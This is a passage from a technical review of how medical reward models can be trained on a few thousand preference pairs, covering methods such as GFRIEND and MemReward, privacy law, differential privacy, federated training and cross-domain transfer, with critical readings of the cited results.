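where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t before writing it. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 5 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The researchers converted this to a score between 0 and 1, exp(−PPL/τ), where τ is a setting they choose. If τ is 10, a judgement with a perplexity of 2 scores 0.82 and one with a perplexity of 8 scores 0.45. A threshold, 0.5 in their worked example, then divides the judgements into four levels. The numbers are the values they suggest.

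| | Reached the labelled answer | Reached the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | Strong accept (2) | Strong reject (−2) |
| Score below the threshold | Weak accept (1) | Weak reject (−1) |

Finally, they paired every accepted judgement with every rejected one. Five judgements on one question, two accepted and three rejected, give six pairs. The model learned from these through a weighted form of DPO:

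$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w \cdot \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(j^+) - r(j^-))}}\right], \qquad w = \log\left(1 + e^{\alpha|g^+ - g^-|}\right)$$

Here j⁺ is an accepted judgement and j⁻ a rejected one, g⁺ and g⁻ are the two judgements' levels, and r is the score that DPO derives from the probability the model assigns to each judgement. The setting α controls how strongly the levels affect the weight w. Without w, this would be the Bradley–Terry loss applied to judgements instead of answers. With α at 1, the weight is 4.02 for a strong accept paired with a strong reject and 2.13 for a weak accept paired with a weak reject, so training most strongly discourages judgements that were confident and wrong.

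If all five judgements on a question agree, there is nothing to pair and the question isn't used in training. Training therefore concentrates on questions where the model's judgements differ, which uses a small dataset efficiently. But the method adds no medical information beyond the original 3,000 labels. If a label is wrong, a confident and correct judgement counts as a strong reject, and training penalizes it most heavily.

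### Medical accuracy and the weak points of the comparison

| Judge | Trained on 3,000 samples | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | No | 51% |
| Auto-J | No | 60% |
| Prometheus2 | No | 63% |
| GenRM | No | 65% |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | Yes | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | Yes | 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted | No | 80% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | No | 81% |
| GFRIEND | Yes | 83% |

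Zhao and colleagues list only the two scalar models and GFRIEND as trained on 3,000 samples, presumably the medical pairs in this test. Auto-J, Prometheus2 and GenRM are generative judges that apparently had no such training. We can use their scores to gauge how hard the test is for a general judge, but not to predict how well the same designs would learn from medical data.

GFRIEND's 15-point lead over the Bradley–Terry model is the main evidence for the method. That is 75 of the 500 pairs, too many to be due to chance. But the Bradley–Terry model may have been poorly trained. When trained on 3,000 chat pairs in the same study, it scored 46.7% on UltraFeedback and 44.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, two general preference datasets where guessing would score about 50%. It also scored only 61.2% on RewardBench, where the reward model that Zhang, Eack and Chen trained on 10,000 general pairs scored 88.8%.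 Having fewer pairs might explain some of that difference, but it wouldn't normally make a model worse than guessing.

The lead over GPT-4o is ten pairs, well within sampling error. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are general models from 2024, and stronger ones have appeared since. GFRIEND's practical advantage is its small size, because a hospital could run an eight-billion-parameter model on its own computers.

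The source of the rejected answers is also unclear. If a weak language model wrote them all, a judge could succeed by recognising its style, as ChiMed-GPT's first reward model probably did when it reached 98%. The scalar model's 68% suggests that these pairs contain no such easy clue, but a badly trained model might miss a clue that a better one would find.

In tests of partial versions of GFRIEND, replacing the weighted DPO with ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 66.2%, below the scalar model's 68.5%. The weights would therefore account for nearly 18 points, yet with the suggested levels, no value of α can make one pair count even twice as much as another. Such a mild change in emphasis rarely has such a large effect, so another team needs to repeat the result. The full method's score is also slightly higher in these tests than its score elsewhere, and three of the five percentages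 are impossible for a single run on 500 pairs (83.9% would be 419.5 pairs), so they may be averages over several runs.

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) later tested a related method, GEM, also with iCliniq data. GEM samples chains of reasoning and favours those in which the model is uncertain at a few key steps but confident in its final answer. On 500 medical validation samples, it agreed with the expert preference 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a reward model combined with PPO and 70.1% for DPO. The medical comparison leaves out GFRIEND, which scored 83% in the earlier study. However, a baseline with only supervised fine-tuning scored 65.3% here and about 51% in that study, so the two results may not be directly comparable. Neither study shows how well its method works in a specialty missing from the training pairs.

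### Choosing which pairs to label

When a hospital has many unlabelled pairs and few clinician hours, it can choose the pairs that would teach the reward model most. Zhu and colleagues derive a rule for this from their error limit: label the pair for which

$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta}$$

is largest. Δ is the difference between the two answers' features, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the result finite. Suppose that 90 earlier pairs differed only in how clearly the answers were written and 10 only in whether they recommended urgent care, by one unit each time. With λ close to zero, a new pair that differs in clarity gets a value of 1.05 and one that differs in urgent care gets 3.16. The clinician should label the second one.

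The rule can find gaps only if the unlabelled pool contains suitable pairs and the backbone's features reflect the difference that matters. It also doesn't account for how reliable the label will be. The pairs it selects may well involve missing context or emergency referrals, where HealthBench's physicians disagreed most. Several clinicians would then have to label each pair, which would use up part of the saving.

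Other methods choose among pairs that already have labels. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes training reward models on 10% of each of four general datasets, with pairs selected by the difference between the implicit scores a DPO-trained model gives the two answers. This reduces the computation needed for training, but it doesn't save clinicians any time if the pairs are already labeled.

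A developer can also record how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a method that uses agreement between annotators as a sign of strength. The method matched the final RewardBench 2 score of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs, and scored 3.0 points higher with the full dataset. For clinicians' labels, the developer would record whether three doctors agreed or split two to one, not just the majority's choice. The test used general preferences, so the saving in medicine could differ.

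### Spreading labels to similar questions

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a few labelled answers to predict labels for the rest. It builds a graph that links each question to the seven most similar questions and to the chains of reasoning a policy wrote for it, and links each chain to its final answer. A small neural network learns from the labelled answers how to combine information along these links, then predicts whether each unlabelled answer is correct. The policy trains on real labels where they exist and on predicted ones elsewhere.

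The researchers provided labels for 20% of the training questions in mathematics, question answering and programming. Trained on those labelled questions alone, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 75.7% on ten benchmarks, or 95.6% of the score it reached with every label. MemReward raised the average to 77.0%, or 97.3% of the full-label score, closing about 39% of the remaining gap. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it closed 69% of the gap, raising the average from 62.7% to 68.1%, compared with 70.5% with full labels.

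The researchers also used more labels than the 20% counted as labelled. That 20% was 1,108 questions, and they used another 2,217 labelled questions for validation, to choose between versions of the models. A clinic with only 1,100 labelled questions would have to set some of them aside for validation.

Most of these labels record whether an answer is right, which is easier to predict than a preference. Luo and colleagues also tried MemReward on human choices between chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena. Using only the labelled fifth of the pairs gave 57.3% accuracy. MemReward raised this to 59.0%, compared with 63.0% when every pair had a label. The gain is seven or eight of 450 test pairs, too few to rule out chance.

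MemReward didn't test medicine, where similar questions can need opposite answers. "My two-month-old has a fever" and "my two-year-old has a fever" are almost the same sentence, but only the first always calls for urgent assessment. A general text encoder, like the one MemReward uses to find similar questions, would probably link them. The small network can learn to discount a misleading neighbour, but it needs labelled examples of the difference.

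Errors of this kind would also be more harmful than the random ones the researchers simulated. When they reversed 30% of the predicted labels at random, the smaller policy's average fell by only 0.7 points. They leave consistent errors, such as reversing every label about infant fever, to future work.

### Training fewer parameters and starting from a better model

Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by training fewer parameters. They can freeze the backbone and train only the last layer, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common compromise between this and training every weight. It leaves a large table of weights unchanged and trains two thin tables, whose product it adds to the original. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two thin tables of rank 8 have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. With fewer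 trainable numbers, the model is less able to memorise individual pairs but also less able to learn new medicine, so a backbone that can't detect a dangerous drug combination will probably still miss it.

MemReward offers some indirect evidence that training fewer parameters can work, because its text encoder stays frozen and only the small network learns. The researchers compared it with a three-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on the same labels to predict whether answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, the fine-tuned model's predictions improved the average by less than 0.1 points over using the labelled fifth alone. A simple vote among the nearest labelled questions, which needs no training, added 0.3 points, and MemReward added 1.35. A large model evidently gains little from about 1,100 labelled questions when it has to learn to judge from scratch.

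A reward model may do better with a few thousand examples if it has already learned to judge responses. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a general reward model intended for later adaptation. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to write two responses to each question, using 400,000 response pairs without their preference labels. In the second, it learns from general preference labels to name the better response. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, GRAM averaged 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary scalar model and 5.1 points higher than an ordinary generative one. The first stage could suit a hospital, which may have many unlabelled answers, but the researchers used general data for it.

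GRAM also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. For two answers with scores Z_a and Z_b, where the label favours a, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Z_a - Z_b)}} + \varepsilon\,(Z_a - Z_b)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the model widens the difference between the scores. The second term rises as the difference widens. With ε at 0.1, the combined loss is lowest at a difference of 2.2, where the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 90%. This should help most with small datasets, where a large model could otherwise become almost certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

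In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary scalar models did better than generative ones on held-out pairs from the same dataset but worse on RewardBench. A developer who tests only on held-out private pairs could therefore choose the design that does worse on unfamiliar answers.

### Learning curves

The most direct way to find out whether a few thousand examples are enough is to plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training pairs. Zhao and colleagues plot one for GFRIEND, which does much better than the other methods when data are scarce. But the pairs come from the Skywork chat dataset, so the curve doesn't show how many medical pairs GFRIEND needs. Wang and colleagues adapted GRAM to summarisation and avoiding harm, using between zero and 10,000 pairs for each, and concluded that 1,000 to 3,000 were enough, but both tasks are much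 closer to general preference data than a medical consultation is.

The closest thing to a learning curve for specialist work is Zhang, Eack and Chen's counselling experiment, which used a fixed total of 10,000 pairs. The first 5,000 counselling pairs brought nearly all of the gain, so 5,000 or fewer were enough to teach most of what the test could measure. But GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the curve shows how quickly a reward model learns one judge's standard. On Med-RewardBench, where doctors labelled answers to questions about medical images, fine-tuning on 10,000 difficult cases helped less. The small model may have been unable to identify the relevant details in the images, and preference pairs are a poor way to teach that skill.

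Experts' judgements of research ideas seem to be hard to learn too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models built on a 14-billion-parameter backbone and trained on scientists' comparisons. The biology model matched held-out preferences in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Single-field models did slightly better than one general model, but only when their field had plenty of data. A specialty with few pairs may therefore benefit from pooling them with data from other fields.

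A developer with 3,000 private pairs can train on 750, then 1,500, then all of them, and plot accuracy after each run. There should be one curve for new cases from the specialties in the training data and another for a specialty left out of it. If accuracy on the included specialties is still rising at 3,000 pairs, more pairs of the same kind are worth their cost. If it has levelled off while accuracy on the left-out specialty remains low, clinicians should spend their next hours on that specialty.

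## How privacy and data ownership limit training

A hospital with too few preference pairs could pool its records with other hospitals or give them to an outside developer, but privacy law, contracts and commercial secrecy make both difficult. The law rarely forbids training outright, but it often requires removing detail from the records, slows access to them and limits where they can go. The trained model can also leak information about its training data. When researchers mixed preference pairs used to train a model with pairs that weren't, their attack could tell the two apart 93% of the time. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model, gives the strongest protection, but it works by adding noise, which harms the model most when data are scarce.

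### Removing patients' identities in the United States

Suppose a US hospital wants to turn its doctors' online consultations into preference pairs. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers any of these records that could identify a patient. The hospital may use them to treat patients and run its own services, but it generally needs each patient's written authorisation to give them to a company that is building a product. It doesn't need authorisation to share de-identified records, because the rule doesn't cover them. Section 164.514 allows two methods of de-identification.

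Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and the day and month of every date tied to the patient. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a specialist in statistical methods finds that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. This can preserve more detail, but it costs more.

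Medical consultations are harder to anonymize than database records because patients write freely. Software can find a phone number, but a patient who writes "I'm the only midwife on the island" has identified herself without giving a name, date or number. *PrivMedChat* still treats its dialogues as sensitive, even though they had already been through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that replaces identifiers with placeholders, because a rare combination of symptoms can point to one person.

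De-identification can also make the labels worse. If a patient reports a fever that began on 3 March and returned on 9 March, and both dates are removed, a clinician cannot tell whether it came back after six days or six months. Software can write "six days later" instead, but only if it is designed to. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked relevant details, so careless de-identification could add label noise to a dataset that is already small.

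### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which Article 9 bans using unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. A hospital also needs one of the general legal grounds in Article 6 to use the data. The research exception and several others don't depend on consent, so *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) overstates the rule when it says the GDPR prohibits training on private data without explicit consent.

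The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but a record is anonymous only if nobody could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. Replacing a name with a code pseudonymises the record, which generally remains personal data for anyone who could obtain the key linking codes to names. A dataset that counts as de-identified in the United States may therefore still be personal data in Europe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, so a hospital needs to check the current text before relying on this distinction.

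Patients can also withdraw their consent. The hospital can then no longer rely on that consent to use the record in its next training run, though the withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. Removing the record's influence from a model already trained on it usually means retraining the model.

### The European Health Data Space

A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, creates a way for outside developers to get hospital records. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, permitted uses include training, testing and evaluating algorithms as part of research that benefits patients or health professionals. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its chapter on these secondary uses applies only from 26 March 2029, so developers can't get records this way yet.

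Once the route opens, a developer will apply to a national health data access body. The body has three months to decide, the hospital then has three months to deliver the records, and the body has another two to release them. That makes eight months, or 14 if the body grants itself and the hospital a three-month extension each, as the regulation allows. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but this doesn't affect permits already issued.

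The access body must supply anonymised records if those are enough for the developer's purpose. If the developer shows that they aren't, it can get pseudonymised records, and the body or a trusted third party keeps the key. In either case, the developer works inside a secure processing environment, open only to people named in the permit, and may download only non-personal data. A developer that takes personal data out can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

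The download rule covers electronic health data and doesn't mention trained models. But if a reward model's weights reveal facts about individual patients, an access body could reasonably treat them as personal data and keep the model inside the secure environment, which would prevent anyone outside from using it.

### Contracts, trade secrets and outside labelling

Even when records satisfy privacy law, a contract may prohibit their use in training. A consultation website may have promised patients not to share their messages, and a hospital's agreement with a research partner may cover only one project. Labels can also be commercial secrets. A hospital that has paid specialists to compare 3,000 pairs of answers may not want competitors to have the data, in which case nobody outside the hospital can check the reward model's test score against the original pairs.

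The European Health Data Space will weaken this kind of secrecy. According to the text on EUR-Lex, hospitals must identify the parts of their records that need protection as trade secrets, then make the records available anyway. The access body can require a contract between the hospital and the developer, and it must refuse access if a serious risk to the secrets remains. Developers must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, which may worry a company that wants to keep its methods private.

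Sending records to an outside model for labelling is often impossible. GPT-4 labelled UltraMedical's preference pairs and GPT-4o labelled PsyCoPref's, but a hospital would have to send its patients' messages to OpenAI to do the same. Under HIPAA, the hospital would need a contract with the provider that covers identifiable records. Under the European Health Data Space, the permit would have to name the provider, and the model would have to run inside the secure environment. Some providers also forbid customers from using model output, which could include preference labels, to train competing models.

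*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) notes that some government and institutional rules ban moving data off the premises, which leaves local training as the only option. A hospital under such a ban must rely on its own clinicians or on an open model that runs on its own computers. The method in *PrivMedChat* could still be used there, because its rejected replies came from an open Llama model small enough to run on site.

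### What a trained reward model can leak

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so it can't reproduce a patient's message as a chatbot might, but its scores can show whether it was trained on a particular pair. Verhoeven and colleagues found pairs that reward models judged correctly only after training on them. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has the text of such a pair checks whether the model is unusually confident about it, and so learns that the record was in the training data. If all the data came from an HIV clinic, that alone reveals something very private about the patient.

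A generative judge could leak more because it writes text, which might repeat phrases from its training records. The policy trained with a reward model's scores could also leak data. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning leaves detectable traces of individual prompts. It also cites a case where reinforcement learning on harmless facts made it easier to extract personal data that a model had already memorised.

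Feng and colleagues measured membership attacks on preference data. They trained language models on preference pairs, either directly with DPO or through a reward model with PPO. Their attack calculates

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen reply and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the trained model gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability from a reference model that hasn't learned the preferences. If training made the chosen reply much likelier and the rejected one less likely, Δρ is large and the pair was probably in the training data.

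The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Preference data | Training method | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
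| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | DPO | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The attack targeted the policy, and PPO's policy looks almost immune to it. On Stack Exchange, PPO also earned a higher average reward than DPO. But a hospital that shares its reward model releases the model trained directly on the preference pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry loss that DPO applies to its policy. DPO's 0.93 is therefore probably a better guide than PPO's 0.52 to what a released reward model could leak, though only a direct attack on a reward model would settle the question.

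The film-review task, which rewarded positive sentiment, was easy. Mistral could tell chosen from rejected replies more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data, so it could learn the task with little memorising of individual pairs. Medical consultations are probably closer to the technical questions. The attack assumes access to the trained model's probabilities and to a suitable reference model. These assumptions make it close to a worst case, but they are realistic for a hospital that adapts an open model and then releases it.

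Feng and colleagues also conclude from a theorem that smaller datasets carry a higher privacy risk. This is plausible, since a model can fit each of 3,000 pairs more closely than each of 300,000, but the theorem supports it only weakly. The theorem gives a lower limit on the attacker's score for a model that fits its training data closely. With the theorem's overfitting setting, α, at 0.5, increasing the dataset from 3,000 examples to 300,000 lowers that limit by only about 0.0001.

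### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy compares training with a given record and training without it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

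ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the training data. If δ is small enough to ignore, the attacker's confidence can't rise above

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 73% for a budget of 1, 95% for a budget of 3 and 99.9% for a budget of 7. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well.

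Developers usually get this guarantee with DP-SGD, a method that changes how the model learns from each batch of examples. For a reward model, each example is a preference pair.

1. **Clip.** The computer works out each pair's gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that pair. If the list's length (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a limit C, the computer shrinks it to C. With a limit of 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by five and leaves one of length 0.5 alone.
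2. **Average.** It adds up the clipped gradients and divides by the batch size, B. No single pair can now move the average by more than C/B.
3. **Add noise.** It adds a random number to every entry in the average, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC/B. The noise multiplier σ sets how well the noise hides any one pair.
4. **Account.** Every step uses up some of the budget. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total from σ, the number of steps and the chance that a given pair is in a batch.

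Clipping limits what the reward model learns even before any noise is added, because it shrinks the largest weight updates, which come from pairs the model gets wrong. The model may need a large update to learn an unusual case, such as a rare drug reaction that contradicts everything else in the dataset.

### Why small datasets suffer more

A batch of 64 pairs is 2.1% of a dataset of 3,000 and 0.02% of a dataset of 300,000, so each training step is 100 times as likely to use a given pair from the smaller dataset. A step can reveal a pair only if it uses that pair, so the larger dataset needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

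The remaining noise also matters less with the larger dataset. Over three passes, the 3,000 pairs contribute 9,000 clipped gradients in about 141 steps, and the 300,000 pairs contribute 900,000 in about 14,060 steps. Gradients that agree add up in proportion to their number, so their sum is 100 times as large for the larger dataset. Random noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it is 10 times as large. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 10 times as high, even with the same σ.

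*PrivMedChat* shows that smaller datasets need more noise for the same privacy budget. With a budget of 1 and three passes over the data, fine-tuning on 174,957 dialogue examples needed a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.56, while training the reward model on 27,410 preference pairs needed 0.76. A hospital with 3,000 pairs has about a ninth as many as that. Reusing records also increases the noise required: the PPO stage went through 25,968 prompts about 30 times and needed a σ of 3.79.

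The standard guarantee also applies to each training example rather than each patient. If a patient contributed ten pairs, a budget of 1 per pair amounts to a budget of 10 for that patient. The hospital can cap the number of pairs per patient, which discards data, or protect all of a patient's pairs together, which requires more noise.

A less demanding approach protects only the labels. The standard technique flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 12% for a privacy budget ε of 2 and 48% for a budget of 0.1. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on privatised labels for 38,821 pairs from a general chat dataset, then used it to train a policy. The reported score rose from 0.530 at a budget of 0.1 to 0.554 at 0.5 and 0.607 at 2.0. This approach suits data in which the opinion is the sensitive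 part, but in a consultation the patient's message is usually far more sensitive than the clinician's choice between two replies.

### PrivMedChat's budget and results

*PrivMedChat*, a preprint by Sudip Bhujel, applied differential privacy to a whole medical training pipeline. It used public, de-identified dialogues rather than a hospital's own records. Bhujel fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the dialogues, trained a reward model on the pairs of physician and simulated non-expert replies, and then trained the policy with PPO, using DP-SGD at all three stages.

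The paper defines the total privacy budget as the sum of the budgets for the three stages, and gives totals of 1, 3, 5 and 7. But its accounting table assigns the full amount to each stage, so the sums are 3, 9, 15 and 21. A tighter calculation for the three stages together might bring the largest total below 21, but not below 7. The accounting also implies batches of two preference pairs, while the listed settings give effective batches of 16 to 64. If the accounting doesn't match the actual training, even the budgets for the separate stages may be wrong.

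| Model | Stated budget | Sum of stages | Overlap with physician's wording (ROUGE-L) | PubMedQA accuracy | Strongest of six attacks (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 0.133 | 55.4% | 0.518 |
| PPO without privacy | – | – | 0.148 | 63.6% | 0.547 |
| PrivMedChat | 1 | 3 | 0.146 | 55.2% | 0.555 |
| PrivMedChat | 3 | 9 | 0.154 | 53.6% | 0.544 |
| PrivMedChat | 5 | 15 | 0.152 | 54.6% | 0.539 |
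| PrivMedChat | 7 | 21 | 0.156 | 54.6% | 0.545 |

The overlap with physicians' wording supports Bhujel's view that privacy reduces performance only modestly, but the PubMedQA results don't. On this set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, the policy trained without privacy scored about eight points higher than the original model, while the private policies gained nothing. At a stated privacy budget of 7, the policy got 95.3% of the "yes" questions right but only 4.6% of the "no" questions, so it was answering "yes" to almost everything. The private models seem to have learned the physicians' phrasing but not how to tell a supported claim from an unsupported one.

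The attack results provide little evidence of how much the added privacy helped. Attacks on the private models did about as well as attacks on the model trained without privacy, and none did much better than guessing. Bhujel also planted 25 artificial strings in the training data and failed to extract any of them from any model, private or not. He acknowledges that the models trained without privacy also resisted the attacks, and attributes this to the small amount of training. The case for the private models therefore depends on the mathematical guarantee, which is weaker than the stated budgets suggest.

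The paper reports no accuracy for the reward model at any privacy budget. Bhujel argues that noise in the reward model did no harm, because the private policies matched the non-private one on similarity to physicians' replies. But fine-tuning alone, with a privacy budget of 7, had already produced nearly the same scores (0.154 for overlap and 55.0% on PubMedQA). The reward model therefore seems to have changed the policy very little, and these results can't establish whether it was accurate. Three language models used as judges did rate the private policy higher than the private fine-tuned model, at 2.86 to 2.48 overall. They didn't rate the policy trained with PPO without privacy, so their ratings don't measure how much the noise reduced quality.

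In one of the printed examples, a patient with a slipped disc reports a new fever, numbness in one leg and extreme pain. The private policy's answer lists painkillers, muscle relaxants and a warm bath, and the physician recommends other drugs and bed rest. Neither reply mentions urgent assessment, although fever with back pain and new numbness can be signs of a spinal infection. A reward model trained to prefer the physician's reply would learn to reward this omission, and privacy protection would not correct it.

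A hospital could save some of its privacy budget by using public prompts for PPO. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* explains that when the private data are preferences, a policy trained against a private reward model inherits that model's privacy guarantee, so the PPO stage would need no noise or budget of its own. The same paper describes a different approach, in which developers privately train a model to write synthetic prompts and then use those prompts for ordinary training.

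### Federated training across hospitals

Federated training lets hospitals learn from one another's data without exchanging records. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* describes a version in which each participant trains a reward model on its own preference pairs and sends only the model to a coordinating server, which merges the models into one. The paper also proposes a binary selector, a lighter model that needs much less computation to train.

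Merging models works badly when hospitals see different patients. Suppose one hospital has 2,700 dermatology pairs, from which its model learns nothing about emergency referral, so the model's weight for referral stays at 0. Another hospital has 300 pairs from an emergency department, and training on them raises its model's weight to 1. If the server averages the models in proportion to the number of pairs, the merged weight after one round is 0.1, and most of what the second model learned about referral is lost.

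*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) studies a possible remedy. The participants train one or more shared reward models, then each fine-tunes one of them on its own preference pairs without further communication. The emergency department could recover its lost lesson this way, but the dermatology hospital still wouldn't have it.

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) avoids merging. Each participant keeps its own reward model and uses it to score answers sent by the server. One model's scores may run from 0 to 3 and another's from −50 to 50, so each participant subtracts the average of its scores and divides by their standard deviation before replying. If a hospital's scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 3 becomes +2. The model's weights never leave the hospital, but someone who can request enough scores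 might still be able to tell whether a record was in the training data.

*FedRLHF* (2024) compared federated with centralised training on simulated data. Five imaginary film-review platforms trained a language model to write text with a chosen sentiment, and after about 1,500 samples the federated version earned higher rewards than the centralised one. The experiment used a single random seed, and a lasting disadvantage for centralised training would be surprising because it has access to all the same data. Film sentiment is also much easier to judge than a medical reply. Hospitals need a comparison of reward models trained on local records, through federated training and on pooled records, all tested on the same clinician-labelled pairs.

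The shared model's weights can reveal what it trained on, even if the records never leave the hospitals. The hospitals can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise to their updates. But if ten hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own patients from the server, the combined noise is about three times as large as if a trusted server added it once. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, can remove most of the extra noise by letting each hospital add only a share of what is needed.

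## What carries over from one domain to another

A hospital with too few preference pairs of its own can use a reward model from another field unchanged, add its pairs to a general dataset, or combine separately trained models. Adding pairs has the best support, since replacing half of a general dataset with counselling pairs taught a reward model to judge counselling answers without lowering its general accuracy. A model used unchanged on a different dataset is usually less accurate, even when both datasets contain everyday chat. Models trained to check mathematical reasoning miss most errors in medical reasoning, while a model trained on medical reasoning did fairly well on mathematics. Combining specialist models has worked for mathematics, code and safety, but that evidence doesn't cover medicine.

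### From one chat dataset to another

Le and colleagues used six public preference datasets, three on helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on the other two of the same kind, without giving it any examples from them. The table shows the helpfulness results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the datasets' original labels.

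| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model has the highest score on its own test, but on Anthropic Helpful it scores 11.7 points lower than the model trained on that dataset. The average loss over the six transfers is about eight points. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful also differ the most in form, with preferred replies averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. A reward model that has learned to recognize good long replies must then choose between short ones. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and Le and colleagues don't claim to know which difference causes the loss.

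Transfer between two datasets can work well in one direction and badly in the other. The Llama model trained on RAIL picked the safer reply in 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, even though RAIL is the smaller dataset. The PKU-SafeRLHF model scored only 81.2% on RAIL, ten points below the RAIL-trained model.

### When a weaker model supplies the labels

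Most of the study concerns a harder case, in which the labels come from a weaker model. A small teacher model learned from the original labels for half of each dataset, then labelled the other half. A larger student model from the same family learned only from the teacher's labels. The teachers were Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, and the students had eight billion. A hospital would be in a similar position if its clinicians labelled a few hundred pairs and it trained a small model on them to label the rest.

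Le and colleagues score a student by how much it improves on its teacher. They measure this gain on the source dataset, S, and on an unfamiliar target dataset, T. A third measure, the net transfer score, subtracts any loss on the source from the gain on the target:

$$\text{net transfer} = (\text{student}_T - \text{teacher}_T) - \max(0,\ \text{teacher}_S - \text{student}_S)$$

In a method called SEAM, the pretrained student writes reasons and the teacher uses them to choose a label. With Llama as the model and HelpSteer3 as the source dataset, SEAM raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from the teacher's 53.0% to 62.9%, but lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.0% to 58.4%. Subtracting the loss on HelpSteer3 from the gain on Anthropic Helpful gives a net score of −5.7.

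A student trained in the ordinary way on its teacher's labels scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. It beat its teacher on both, so all three measures are positive, even though it did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The measures show whether a student outperforms its teacher, but a developer also needs to know its accuracy to decide whether to use it.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

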